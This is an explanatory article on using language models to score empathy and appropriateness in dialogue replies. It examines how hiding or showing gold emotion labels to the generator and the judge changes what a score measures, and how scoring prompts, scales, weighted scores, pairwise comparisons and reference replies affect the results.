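# Language models as judges of empathy and appropriateness in generated replies, and what happens when emotion labels are hidden from the generator

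## What is being rated, and who knows the speaker's emotion

In language model research, empathy evaluation means scoring how well a model replies to someone talking about an emotional experience. In automated evaluation, one language model writes the reply and another scores it for qualities such as empathy and appropriateness. Developers of chatbots, emotional-support systems and voice assistants use these scores to compare systems because paying people to rate thousands of replies is slow and expensive.

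Suppose a person types, "My brother finally moved out of the flat we shared." This person is the speaker, the model that replies is the generator, and the model that scores the reply is the judge. Test messages of this kind usually come from a dataset that also records what the speaker felt. That record is called the gold emotion label, where "gold" means that researchers treat it as correct. The label here could be "lonely" or "relieved", and the message does not show which. The word "finally" slightly suggests relief, but people also use it about a departure they have dreaded for months.

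If the generator answers, "Congratulations, you must love having the place to yourself!", a judge with the label "lonely" in its prompt will probably mark the reply as a blunder, but the same judge without the label may well rate it as warm and fitting. The meaning of the score therefore depends on which quality the judge rates and on whether the generator and the judge each had the label, and published studies differ on both.

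### From word overlap to model judges

Dialogue researchers at first borrowed their automatic scores from machine translation. The best known, BLEU, counts how many of the short word sequences in a generated text also occur in a human-written reference text, and penalises texts that are too short. Overlap is a usable sign of quality in translation because good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other, but good replies to the same message may share no words. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an exchange in which one person suggests a film for the evening. The recorded answer turns the film down in favour of something active, while a model's answer accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Either reply would be acceptable in a real conversation, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0.

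They also compared several such metrics with human ratings. On Twitter conversations, the best metric reached a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 means the metric and the people ranked the replies in the same order. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no metric's correlation was distinguishable from zero. When the human judges were split into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95, so the weak results were due to the metrics.

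In *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) also found that BLEU and human ratings of empathy ranked two models differently. One model composed its replies, and the other picked them from human-written ones. The composing model had the higher BLEU score, 6.27 against 5.88, but human raters gave it 3.25 out of 5 for empathy and gave the picking model 3.76.

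In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) point out that human ratings are unstable and hard to reproduce, because researchers can seldom rehire the same raters, and those who return have already seen the task. They proposed giving a language model the same instructions, texts and questions that human raters get. They tested this on 400 short stories, half written by people and half by the early language model GPT-2, and compared the models' ratings with those of three English teachers. The two strongest models they tested rated the human-written stories higher, as the teachers did, while two weaker models rated neither group clearly higher. Agreement on individual stories was weaker. The rank correlation between the teachers and one of the strong models ranged from 0.12 for grammar to 0.43 for relevance, so the method is better supported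 for comparing two large groups of texts than for scoring a single text.

Stories are also quite different from replies to an unhappy person. *SD-Eval* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to that case because it is a benchmark of replies to spoken utterances. On it, scores from model judges tracked human ratings better than BLEU and similar metrics did. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) add a reason to use model judges that is specific to empathy. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, tend not to read complex guidelines, and experts who would follow them are too few for large evaluations.

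### Empathy and appropriateness

"Empathy" covers several things, so a judge needs to be told which to look for. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022) take two components from psychology in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*. Affective empathy, which they call emotional empathy, is the observer's own emotional reaction to another person. Cognitive empathy is inferring that person's state of mind, mainly by taking their point of view, and psychologists call the accuracy of these inferences empathic accuracy. A reply such as "I'm so sorry" expresses affective empathy, while "The evenings must be quiet without him" expresses cognitive empathy. The second reply gets the mood wrong if the speaker is enjoying the quiet.

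Kumar and colleagues study empathic communication rather than empathy as a personal trait, because a judge has only words to go on. Empathic communication means responding sensitively to someone's emotions so that they feel understood. It also matters whose view is measured, since expressed empathy is the understanding and care that an observer finds in the words of a reply, while perceived empathy is how understood and cared for the recipient feels. In *Empathic Conversations*, Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues (2022) collected three viewpoints on 500 conversations about distressing news articles: participants' reports of their own feelings about the article, their ratings of their partner's empathy, and outsiders' ratings of every turn.

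*Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses* (Xu and Jiang, 2024) found that expressed and perceived empathy were related but distinct in customer-service conversations. Perceived sympathy averaged 3.48 out of 5 when the agent expressed sympathy and 3.04 when the agent did not. Perceived helpfulness was almost the same in both cases (3.87 and 3.86), and it was the aspect that correlated most strongly with satisfaction with the conversation (0.58, compared with 0.10 for sympathy). The raters were outsiders imagining themselves as the customer, and Xu and Jiang acknowledge that outsiders may judge perceived empathy imperfectly. A model judge is also an outsider. One set of questions that Kumar and colleagues examine, called Perceived Empathy, asks how far a reply would make the other person feel understood, validated or cared for. A judge answering these questions is predicting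 how the recipient would feel, and the recipient may disagree.

Another quality is appropriateness, which is how well a reply fits the conversation and the speaker's state. "Has he found somewhere nearby?" fits the message about the brother well but shows hardly any empathy. "I'm heartbroken for you" expresses strong feeling, but it is absurd if the speaker is relieved and probably overdone if the speaker is lonely.

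Researchers often treat empathy and appropriateness as one quality. According to Lahnala and colleagues, most work on language technology loosely defines empathy as understanding another person's feelings and responding appropriately, which makes appropriateness part of empathy. Of the 48 papers they classified, 28 had a vague definition or none, and 30 measured empathy with a single label or rating. In *EmoLLM* (2026), the judge is still prompted to give one score for "empathic appropriateness", which covers warmth, validation, lack of judgment and fit to the user's needs. *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* (2026), on spoken dialogue, instead divides appropriateness into four scores, for supporting the user's needs, wording, understanding of the emotion and emotional support. A cold but relevant reply could score badly under the first scheme and still do well on two of the four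 scores in the second.

Two datasets labelled "empathy" may have little in common, and there is some evidence that such differences matter in practice. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) trained small models on one of 18 empathy-related tasks and then adapted them to each of the others. How finely a task's creators had defined empathy, and how directly their labels matched that definition, predicted transfer success better than features such as dataset size or text similarity. Tasks that labelled specific components of empathy helped more often, and did harm less often, than tasks with broad ratings.

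### Two sets of questions

Many later studies took their questions from one of two sources. The first is EmpatheticDialogues, the dataset that Rashkin and colleagues built. Their raters answered three questions on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"):

- **Empathy/Sympathy:** whether the replies showed understanding of the feelings of the person describing the experience.
- **Relevance:** "did the responses seem appropriate to the conversation? Were they on-topic?"
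- **Fluency:** whether the rater could understand the replies, and whether the language seemed accurate.

The appropriateness question is called "relevance", and a rater can answer it without considering the speaker's emotion. The reply "Has he found somewhere nearby?" could score a 5 for relevance. Although the heading of the empathy question mentions sympathy, the question is only about understanding, which is the cognitive side of empathy.

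The second source is EPITOME, a framework for expressed empathy from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) developed it with clinical psychologists, adapting scales from face-to-face therapy to short written replies on peer-support sites. Annotators mark each of its three mechanisms as absent, weak or strong. The examples below come from the paper, and all are replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

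| Mechanism | What the reply does | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Communicates an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings or experiences that the post leaves out | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

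A reply that only gives advice counts as no empathy on all three, so telling the speaker in the flat to advertise for a new flatmate would score nothing, even if the advice was useful.

EPITOME gives higher ratings to more specific replies, but specificity is risky when a message is ambiguous. "You must miss him" is a strong interpretation that may be wrong, while "Is it lonely without him, or are you glad of the space?" is a strong exploration with little risk of error. The eight trained crowdworkers who annotated about 10,000 pairs of posts and replies for Sharma and colleagues had no recorded emotion to check the replies against, so a plausible guess could count as a strong interpretation even when it was wrong. If the judge's prompt includes a gold emotion label, the judge can check the guess, so its rating no longer measures the same thing.

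### How EmpatheticDialogues came to hide its labels

EmpatheticDialogues contains 24,850 conversations written by 810 US workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each worker chose an emotion word and described, in one to three sentences, a situation in which they had felt that way. Rashkin and colleagues used 32 emotion words, from "surprised" and "furious" to "nostalgic" and "faithful", and steered workers towards the less popular ones to keep the numbers roughly even. The list includes "lonely" but not "relieved", so a relieved speaker's story would have to go under a similar label such as "content".

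Workers then talked in pairs. The speaker opened a conversation about the situation, the listener answered, and they exchanged four to eight messages in all. The listener saw neither the emotion word nor the written description, and had to rely on what the speaker said.

Rashkin and colleagues withheld the same two things from models tested in the listener's place, "to emulate a normal conversation". This is sensible, since people seldom state their emotion in a single word before they start talking. One variant of their models received an emotion word predicted by a classifier in front of the message, but the gold label stayed hidden. Rashkin and colleagues do not state whether the people who rated the replies could see the label.

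A careful reader may still be able to infer a hidden label from what the generator received. EmpatheticDialogues prompts vary greatly in how much they reveal. Debnath and Conlan (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a Corpus for Empathetic Engagement*, searched 19,306 of the dataset's prompts and found the label word itself in about 5% of them and a word with a similar meaning in about 11%. Hiding the label conceals almost nothing in these cases. Debnath and Conlan's larger complaint is that nobody checked whether the situations convey their labels at all. Some labels, such as "prepared", are arguably not emotions, and others overlap, such as "afraid" and "terrified". The best classifier that Rashkin and colleagues trained on the dataset picked the recorded label 48% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guessing, although a stronger model might recover more.

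*Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qi, 2026) reprints a conversation that shows how loosely an emotion label can be tied to what the speaker says. The speaker remembers watching fireworks with a best friend, says she misses her, and adds that they no longer talk. The gold label is "sentimental", but the 32 labels also include "nostalgic", "sad" and "lonely", and a reader could reasonably choose any of them.

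Practice has also moved away from the original rule. Qi follows a newer "situation-aware" setting, in which the generator receives the speaker's written description along with the conversation and has to predict the label while composing its reply. The label is still hidden, but the description gives the generator more information than the human listener had.

### Four arrangements

Either model, the generator or the judge, may or may not have the label, which gives four arrangements.

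| Generator sees the label | Judge sees the label | What the score can test |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | How well the generator responds to a stated emotion |
| Yes | No | Whether a reply written with the label also suits a reader who has only the conversation |
| No | Yes | Whether the reply suits the recorded emotion, through recognition, skill or luck |
| No | No | Whether the reply suits the conversation as written, whatever the speaker really felt |

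*Sympatheia* (2026) describes a voice assistant that adapts to the user's emotion. Its evaluation gave the emotion to both the rival systems and the raters. The systems received it as a label in their instructions, and the raters, who were humans rather than a model, scored how well each reply suited it. The queries were worded neutrally, like the sentence about the brother, so any adaptation had to come from the stated emotion. A common failure among the rivals was to give nearly the same reply whichever emotion the prompt named. This setup exposes that failure clearly, but it cannot show whether a system would have noticed the emotion unaided.

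When neither the generator nor the judge has the emotion label, the judge has only the conversation to go on, so it can give a high score to a reply that treats the speaker in the fireworks story as sad. But the judge may also misread a conversation in the same way as the generator, with no label to reveal the mistake. If both take the brother's departure for good news, the judge gives "Congratulations" a high score even though the speaker is lonely.

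Giving the label only to the generator is most useful as a control. If the speaker never mentioned loneliness, a judge without the label would think the reply "I'm sorry you're feeling so lonely" assumes too much. If replies written with the label still score higher with this judge, the label has improved them in a way that the conversation supports.

In the remaining case, the judge has the label and the generator does not. Suppose "Congratulations" gets 2 out of 10 against the label "lonely". The generator may have overlooked a cue, recognised the emotion but answered it clumsily, or had no cue to find, and the score alone can't show which. Ao and colleagues' experiment helps distinguish these explanations. They compared three generators built on the same language model, and their judge had the user's emotion in its prompt each time. One generator received the transcript with the gold label,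 which they treat as an upper bound. Another received the recording, and the third received only an automatic transcript. The recordings came from collections in which people say the same words in different emotional tones, and Ao and colleagues had removed those where the sentiment of the words matched that of the voice. The transcript-only generator was therefore working from words that gave little hint of the emotion or suggested the wrong one, so its low marks for missing the emotion mostly reflect its input. The generator with the recording could in principle have detected the emotion from the voice, so its distance from the upper bound comes closer to measuring how often it failed to do so.

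## How a scoring prompt turns a reply into a number

The judge in most of these evaluations is a general-purpose language model not specially trained for grading. It returns a score because it is prompted to, so what a 4 out of 5 means depends heavily on the prompt's wording. The example prompt below is for the message about the brother and leaves out the gold emotion label.

A scoring prompt can tell a language model to act as an experienced rater of supportive conversations and rate how well a reply shows an understanding of what the speaker may be feeling. The model is told to use only the speaker's message as evidence and to ignore grammar and the usefulness of any advice. A reply scores 1 if it ignores the speaker's feelings or contradicts the message, 2 if it refers to feelings in a stock phrase that would suit almost any message, 3 if it assumes one particular feeling that the message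 allows but does not establish, 4 if it fits the feelings that the message supports but only in general terms, and 5 if it picks up details of the situation and leaves room for any feeling that the message leaves open. The prompt also includes the message, such as "My brother finally moved out of the flat we shared," and the reply to rate, such as "Congratulations, you must love having the place to yourself!" It asks the model to explain its rating in one or two sentences, then write "Score:" and a whole number from 1 to 5.

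### The parts of the prompt

The opening sentence gives the judge a role. Roles are common in published prompts, but they do little to specify what to measure. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, used language models to make doctors' replies to patients more empathetic. Their prompt describes the judge as an expert in comparing empathy but never defines empathy, an omission they list as a limitation.

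The definition of the aspect comes next. It should cover what doesn't count as well as what does, so the example excludes grammar and advice. Some definitions hardly go beyond the name of the aspect. In *ES4R*, a paper on a system that answers spoken messages, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask GPT-5 to consider whether each reply "shows empathy and appropriate emotional understanding". *I Understand How You Feel* (Pang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies emotional validation, which means telling people that their feelings make sense. Its definitions list behaviours a rater can look for in the text. To score well on "acknowledges feelings", for example, a reply has to name or mirror what the user feels.

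Under the score descriptions above, the congratulations should get a 3, because relief is possible but the message does not establish it. "I understand how you feel" should get a 2, and "Is it lonely without him, or are you glad of the space?" should get a 5. The order of the levels is also a judgement. The example ranks a confident guess above a stock phrase because the guess at least responds to the situation. Someone who thinks a wrong guess hurts more than a cliché could swap levels 2 and 3, which would lower the congratulations to a 2.

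If the prompt doesn't describe what each score means, the difference between a 6 and a 7 depends on the judge model, and readers of the results cannot find out what it was. Gao and colleagues describe none of the eleven points on their scale from 0 to 10. *EmoLLM* describes every level in its prompt for the user's emotional state, from 1 (highly distressed) to 5 (relieved or stable), but gives only the range in its prompt for empathic appropriateness. In *Empathic Prompting*, Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that receives readings of the user's facial expression. Their judge rates the chatbot's empathy from 1 to 10, using a prompt that describes four bands of scores but not the individual scores within each band.

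After the dialogue and the reply, the prompt may ask for reasons, and it ends with an output format that a program can read. Gao and colleagues have the judge put its score between two tags. In *APTNESS*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate replies from 1 to 7 on six criteria and showed it a sample answer with the scores filled in, including 4 for empathy and 7 for coherence. The judge's scores might drift towards those in the sample, though Hu and colleagues did not test for this. Leaving the sample scores blank avoids the risk.

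The six prompts differ in almost every respect:

| Prompt | Aspects in one call | Scale | Described levels | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | One | 0 to 10 | No | Before the score |
| *EmoLLM* | Three | 1 to 5 for appropriateness, yes or no for the others | Not for appropriateness | None |
| Hu and colleagues | Six | 1 to 7 | No | None |
| Pang and colleagues | Five, plus an overall score | Up to 7 for each aspect | No | After the scores |
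| Stacchio and colleagues | One | 1 to 10 | Four bands | Three checks before the score |
| Luo and colleagues | One | Choice between two replies, or a tie | Not applicable | None |

### Several qualities in one score

A compound criterion combines several qualities in one number. *EmoLLM*'s rubric for empathic appropriateness joins its four parts with plus signs but gives them no weights. Suppose the speaker in the flat is lonely, and the judge detects this and averages four marks out of 5. The congratulations might get 5 for warmth, 3 for validation, 5 for non-judgment and 1 for fit, which averages 3.5. "Has he found somewhere nearby?" might get 2, 2, 5 and 5, which also averages 3.5. A warm reply that misreads the speaker would then score the same as a cooler one that is relevant. The judge might instead treat fit as a minimum requirement and give the congratulations a 1.

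On scenarios drawn from EmpatheticDialogues, training raised *EmoLLM*'s empathic appropriateness score from 3.84 to 4.92. That is a large gain on a five-point scale, but it could come from warmer wording, a better fit or both. The separate score for the user's emotional state at the end of the conversation does not show which. Another language model plays the user in these tests, and on the same scenarios the two scores ranked four commercial models in nearly opposite orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest appropriateness score of the four (4.69) and the lowest emotional state score (3.49), while GPT-5 nano had the highest emotional state score (4.41) but came third for appropriateness (4.06).

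Gao and colleagues score empathy separately, but one of their other three headings, "quality", is misleading. They define it as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, which are general standards for an AI assistant and not specific to emotion. The speech model LLaMA-Omni 2 scored 7.93 for quality and 5.99 for empathy, while BLSP-Emo, a rival designed for emotional speech, scored 7.07 and 7.56. A reader who took "quality" to mean the quality of the emotional support would wrongly choose LLaMA-Omni 2.

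Stacchio and colleagues' prompt combines several criteria too, but this is harder to notice because they share the single heading "empathy support". The judge checks whether the reply acknowledges the user's feelings, uses supportive language and asks gentle open questions. A reply that lacks one of these, such as the open question, typically falls in the 6 to 8 band. "The evenings must be quiet without him" could miss the top band because it asks no question, however well it captures the speaker's mood. Under EPITOME, which has three separate mechanisms, the same reply would count as an interpretation without an exploration, so a reader could see what was missing. The pass mark is 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, so a missing question can also decide whether a reply passes.

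The obvious remedy is to score each quality separately, as Pang and colleagues do with five criteria. Separate scores also show which criteria barely distinguish one system from another. Every system they tested averaged between 6.95 and 7.00 for safety and boundaries, whereas scores for acknowledging feelings ranged from 3.03 to 6.05. The safety score may still help flag bad replies, but including it in an average makes the systems look more alike.

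The judge must also give a weighted overall score, but the reported totals don't always fit the separate scores. In English, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on all five criteria with plain instructions than after extra training on validating replies. On acknowledging feelings, the averages were 5.34 and 3.66. Yet its overall score was lower with plain instructions, at 61.33 against 63.25. No fixed set of positive weights can produce that result. The cause could be the judge's arithmetic or an error in the table, but either way it is safer to collect the separate scores and calculate the total in code, with published weights.

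### One call or several

A judge can return several scores in one call. Hu and colleagues obtained all six of theirs with a single call per reply. Their main comparison covered six systems on 240 dialogue turns, so it needed 1,440 judge calls instead of the 8,640 that one call per criterion would have required.

When a judge model gives six scores in one answer, its overall impression of the reply may influence each score. In Hu and colleagues' results, empathy correlated strongly with "identification", which is how deeply a reply explores the speaker's situation and identifies their problems. The correlation was 0.92 on short dialogues and 0.97 on long ones. They read this as support for the idea that understanding someone is a central part of empathy. It may also reflect overlapping definitions, since their empathy criterion includes understanding the speaker's experiences, or the judge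 giving both scores in the same answer. Each correlation is also based on only six system averages, so one unusual system could change it a good deal.

However, when Hu and colleagues gave Llama 3 sample empathetic replies to draw on, its empathy score on short dialogues rose from 5.72 to 6.22, while its score for suggestions fell from 3.87 to 2.13. A judge can evidently separate some criteria within one call. Separate calls are most likely to be worth the money for closely related criteria, such as warmth and understanding. A cheap check is to score a sample of replies both ways and see whether the correlations between criteria fall when the calls are separate.

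### Reasons, examples and scale length

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The judge's written reasons can therefore influence its score only if it writes them first. Otherwise, they can only justify a number it has already given. Gao and colleagues ask for a justification of less than three sentences and then the score, while Pang and colleagues list the scores before the explanations. The order matters less for the many current models that work through a problem before they begin their visible answer.

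People can also check written reasons. If the judge gives the congratulations a 5 and writes that the speaker is plainly delighted, a researcher can see that it read too much into "finally", which the score alone would not show.

A prompt can include worked examples, which are replies that have already been judged, to show the judge what a vague definition means in practice. But if the only example of a 5 ends with a question, the judge may start rewarding questions. Luo and colleagues report that EMRank, a 2024 method for judging the empathy of medical replies, ran the judge with no examples, with one and with several, and then took a majority vote. The vote agreed with people better than any of the three alone, so no single number of examples was clearly the right one.

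Scales in these studies have between five and eleven points. A longer scale allows finer distinctions only if the judge uses the extra points consistently, and writing a distinct description for each of eleven levels is difficult. Differences also look bigger on a longer scale. Gao and colleagues' system beat its nearest rival on empathy by 0.31 points, about 3% of the scale's range, while *EmoLLM*'s gain of 1.08 points is 27% of its range. These percentages are only a rough guide, because one step on an undescribed scale has no fixed meaning. None of these studies tested whether changing the scale length, or the order of reasons and score, would have brought the judge closer to human ratings.

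### G-Eval and the weighted score

Whole-number scores are coarse. If a judge gives most replies a 4, its scores barely distinguish better replies from worse ones. G-Eval, a method published in 2023, gets a finer score from the same scale. As Stacchio and colleagues describe it, the prompt contains instructions with criteria and a list of evaluation steps, and the judge then fills in a form. G-Eval computes the final score using the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers.

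Just before a judge writes its score, it has a probability for each token that could come next. Suppose that for one reply these are 0.1 for "3", 0.6 for "4" and 0.3 for "5". A judge that simply writes its most likely answer gives a 4. G-Eval multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results:

0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2

If another reply has probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 on the same three scores, its most likely score is also 4, but its weighted score is 3.8. The method can therefore rank replies that would otherwise tie. The 0.4 gap between the two weighted scores comes from the judge's probabilities, though, and people may not see the same difference.

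The weighted average also treats the steps of the scale as equal. In the sample prompt, the step from a stock phrase to a confident guess may not be the same size as the step from a general reply to a detailed one. An average can also hide a conflict, since a judge that is certain of a 3 and a judge that is split evenly between 1 and 5 both produce a weighted score of 3. When the message is ambiguous, a split may mean that the reply is excellent on one reading and terrible on another, so it is worth keeping the probabilities as well as their average.

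Many commercial interfaces do not return these probabilities, so researchers usually run the same prompt many times and average the scores. They set the temperature, which controls the model's randomness, to 1 so that answers appear about as often as their probabilities imply. At a temperature of zero, the judge in the example would answer 4 nearly every time. Its individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, so an average of five runs would typically differ from the true 4.2 by about 0.27, and an average of 20 runs by about 0.13. If an interface returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, a researcher can keep the tokens that are valid scores and divide each one's probability by the sum of the probabilities kept.

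If the judge writes its reasons before scoring, repeated runs have one advantage over reading the probabilities once. The probabilities from a single run apply only to the reasons the judge happened to write, whereas each new run produces new reasons. But repetition removes only random variation. A judge that always takes "finally" as a sign of relief will make the same mistake in all 20 runs. Averaging several different judges can reduce such errors if the judges make different ones, but models trained on similar text may well share them.

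### Choosing between two replies

A judge can score one reply at a time (pointwise judging) or choose the better of two (pairwise judging). With pairwise judging, it doesn't have to apply a scale consistently across thousands of replies. However, the verdict doesn't show whether either reply is good, and the order of the replies can affect it. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as systems are added, with six systems making 15 pairs.

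Pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison can lead to different conclusions. Gao and colleagues tested two versions of their system, each with one component removed. GPT-5, scoring pointwise, gave them 7.51 and 5.90 for empathy. Three researchers who specialise in emotional dialogue then compared each version with the full system on 100 conversations. They preferred the full system's empathy in 76.3% of judgements against the version GPT-5 had scored 7.51, and in 65.1% against the version it had scored 5.90, so they seem to have ranked the two versions in the opposite order. Their definition of empathy also differed from GPT-5's, so the format may not be the cause.

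A pairwise prompt also has to allow or forbid ties. EMRank forbade them, so the judge had to call one reply more empathetic even when the two were nearly identical. Luo and colleagues added a third answer, that both replies are "equally empathetic", and called the result 3EM-Ranker. To test it, they asked three men who had had prostate cancer surgery to compare a doctor's reply with one from Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the same three options. The alignment score with these patients was 0.57 with Qwen3 as the judge and 0.55 with LLaMA 3. The earlier figure for EMRank was 0.23.

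The comparison doesn't show that the third option caused the whole improvement. Luo and colleagues took the 0.23 from the earlier EMRank paper and did not rerun the old prompt on the new data, so the raters, replies and judge models may all have differed. The judges also hardly used the new option on pairs of this kind. In comparisons of doctors' replies with Gemini's across the whole dataset, Qwen3 left at most about 3% of pairs without a winner and LLaMA 3 less than 1%, so the judges' own ties can explain little of the gain. The option may have mattered more for the patients, who no longer had to pick a winner when they saw no difference.

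Qwen3 and LLaMA 3 judged with the same prompt and the same three options, but they differed widely in how often they declared a tie when both replies came from a language model. Luo and colleagues had the model Mistral edit doctors' replies in two ways, once with a simple instruction and once with stricter rules against adding medical content. When the two edits were compared with each other, Qwen3 declared a tie in about 58% of pairs and LLaMA 3 in less than 1%. The judges also disagreed about which replies were better. When Mistral's edits under the simple instruction were compared with replies it had written from scratch, Qwen3 preferred the edits in 54.0% of pairs and the new replies in 6.7%, while LLaMA 3 preferred the edits in 25.1% and the new replies in 74.9%.

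Luo and colleagues checked cases that Qwen3 had called ties, found the replies very similar, and concluded that Qwen3 was the better-calibrated judge. That is plausible, although the two judges' alignment scores differed by only 0.02. The effect of adding a tie option therefore depends on the judge, since one may use it constantly and another almost never.

A researcher could measure the effect of the third answer itself by running the same judge twice on the same pairs, once with that option and once without it, and comparing both sets of verdicts with the same human choices. The pairs should include many close ones, because the option can change the result on those. The same method works for any other part of a prompt, such as the score descriptions or the order of reasons and score, as long as only that part changes between runs.

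## What the judge should and should not be shown

A scoring prompt has to contain the reply and nearly always includes the message it answers. Researchers can add earlier turns, a description of the speaker's situation, the gold emotion label, a reference reply, the speaker's next message, the name of the system, or the experimental condition, such as whether the generator had the label. Most of these additions help the judge catch some bad replies but can also lead it to misjudge good ones.

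| Addition | What it lets the judge detect | How it can distort the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue history | Replies that ignore or contradict an earlier turn | The judge may overlook the turn that matters in a long history |
| Situation description | Replies that clash with the facts | It may contain facts the generator never had, or the emotion in other words |
| Gold emotion label | Replies to a different emotion | The judge may reject other reasonable readings |
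| Reference reply | Replies that fall well short of a good answer | The judge may reject good replies that differ from it |
| Speaker's next message | How the speaker reacted | The judge may reward luck or the speaker's politeness |
| System name | Nothing about the reply | The system's reputation may raise or lower the score |
| Experimental condition | What the generator could have known | The judge may make allowances or expect a certain result |

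### Earlier turns and the speaker's situation

Suppose the speaker in the flat had written two turns earlier, "I haven't slept properly since he told me he was going." A judge would need to see that turn to tell that "Congratulations" ignores it. *Context Does Matter* (2024), a study of dialogue systems that help people with practical tasks, found that human raters who weren't shown the earlier turns gave more positive ratings, possibly because they had too little evidence to mark a reply down.

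Very long dialogues also make raters less accurate, so the study tried giving them summaries written by GPT-4. Summarizing an emotional conversation is riskier because it involves interpretation. If the summary describes the speaker as "glad to have the flat back", the judge has in effect received an emotion label, which may be wrong.

Situation descriptions can have the same effect. *EmoLLM* used GPT-5 mini to condense test dialogues into short scenarios for the judge's prompt. The published example describes "someone who feels emotionally overloaded and drained", which gives the judge the emotion even though the prompt has no field for a label.

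A situation description may also contain facts that never come up in the conversation. In EmpatheticDialogues, the speaker writes it beforehand and might mention, for example, that their brother was their only relative in the city. If only the judge has this description, it can mark a reply down for missing a fact the generator was never given. Unless the experiment is meant to test the effect of that difference, the judge and the generator should have the same description and the same conversation turns.

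### The same judge with and without the source

The most direct evidence on how much a judge's input matters comes from factual tasks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested judges with and without the source that the judged text had to respect. Depending on the task, the source was a news article, a set of retrieved passages, a sentence to translate or the user's instructions. The judge model, its settings and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The experiments used seven public benchmarks and three judge models, though not every model was run on every benchmark.

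In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieves three passages and answers that they don't give a cost. The judge flagged no problems with this cautious answer in three separate runs without the passages, but with the passages it flagged that one of them gives a price range per square foot.

The clearest result comes from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The judges were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims they flagged and the share of supported claims they did not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. On 1,100 claims, the three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but was hardly any better without the document.

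Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak give a general reason why a stronger model can't make up for missing information. If two situations call for different verdicts but look identical in the judge's prompt, the judge will get at least one wrong. The message about the brother creates this problem. Suppose "Congratulations" deserves 2 out of 10 if the speaker is lonely and 8 if the speaker is relieved, and both cases are equally common. A judge that sees only the message has to give both the same score, and any score from 2 to 8 is wrong by 3 points on average.

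The source did not help judges equally on every task. On the dialogue part of HaluEval, a benchmark of true and invented statements, it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639. On translations out of English, the share of errors that judges found fell by 7 to 11 percentage points when they had the original sentence. So a judge may have the right information and still use it badly.

How the source was presented to the judge also mattered. On a set of 166 answers, a judge shown only the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint reduced false alarms to 2.88. It would be easy to number the speaker's turns in an empathy prompt and ask the judge to cite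 the turn that supports its reading of the emotion. This might prevent some scores based on an emotion the speaker never expressed, though nobody seems to have tested it on empathy.

### Reference replies

Many evaluation datasets come with a reference reply, so it is tempting to give it to the judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested this on FRANK, a benchmark of news summaries in which each sentence is labelled as correct or not. They measured precision, the share of the judge's complaints that pointed at a real error. It was 0.544 when the judge had only the summary and 0.739 when it also had the article. Adding a correct, human-written summary of the same article brought it back down to 0.579. The reference had removed most of what the article had gained:

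(0.739 − 0.579) / (0.739 − 0.544) = 0.82, or 82%

With the reference, the judge flagged 70% of correct sentences instead of 31%, but it did not miss more errors. A summary leaves out most of an article, so a true sentence may have no counterpart in the reference and look unsupported. The judge could have checked such a sentence against the article, but it seems to have relied mainly on the reference. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, though they did not measure this.

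By contrast, a reference answer helped the judge on questions with a single correct answer. On HaluEval's questions, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer alone, 0.852 with the background knowledge, and 0.645 with neither. Part of this advantage is trivial, because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference. The two experiments suggest that a reference helps when only one answer is acceptable and harms when it is one of many acceptable answers.

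Replies to an emotional message are like summaries in that a good one can differ from the reference. Suppose the reference is "The evenings must be quiet without him." The reply "Is it lonely without him, or are you glad of the space?" is at least as good, but a judge that compares the two may mark it down for not assuming the person is lonely.

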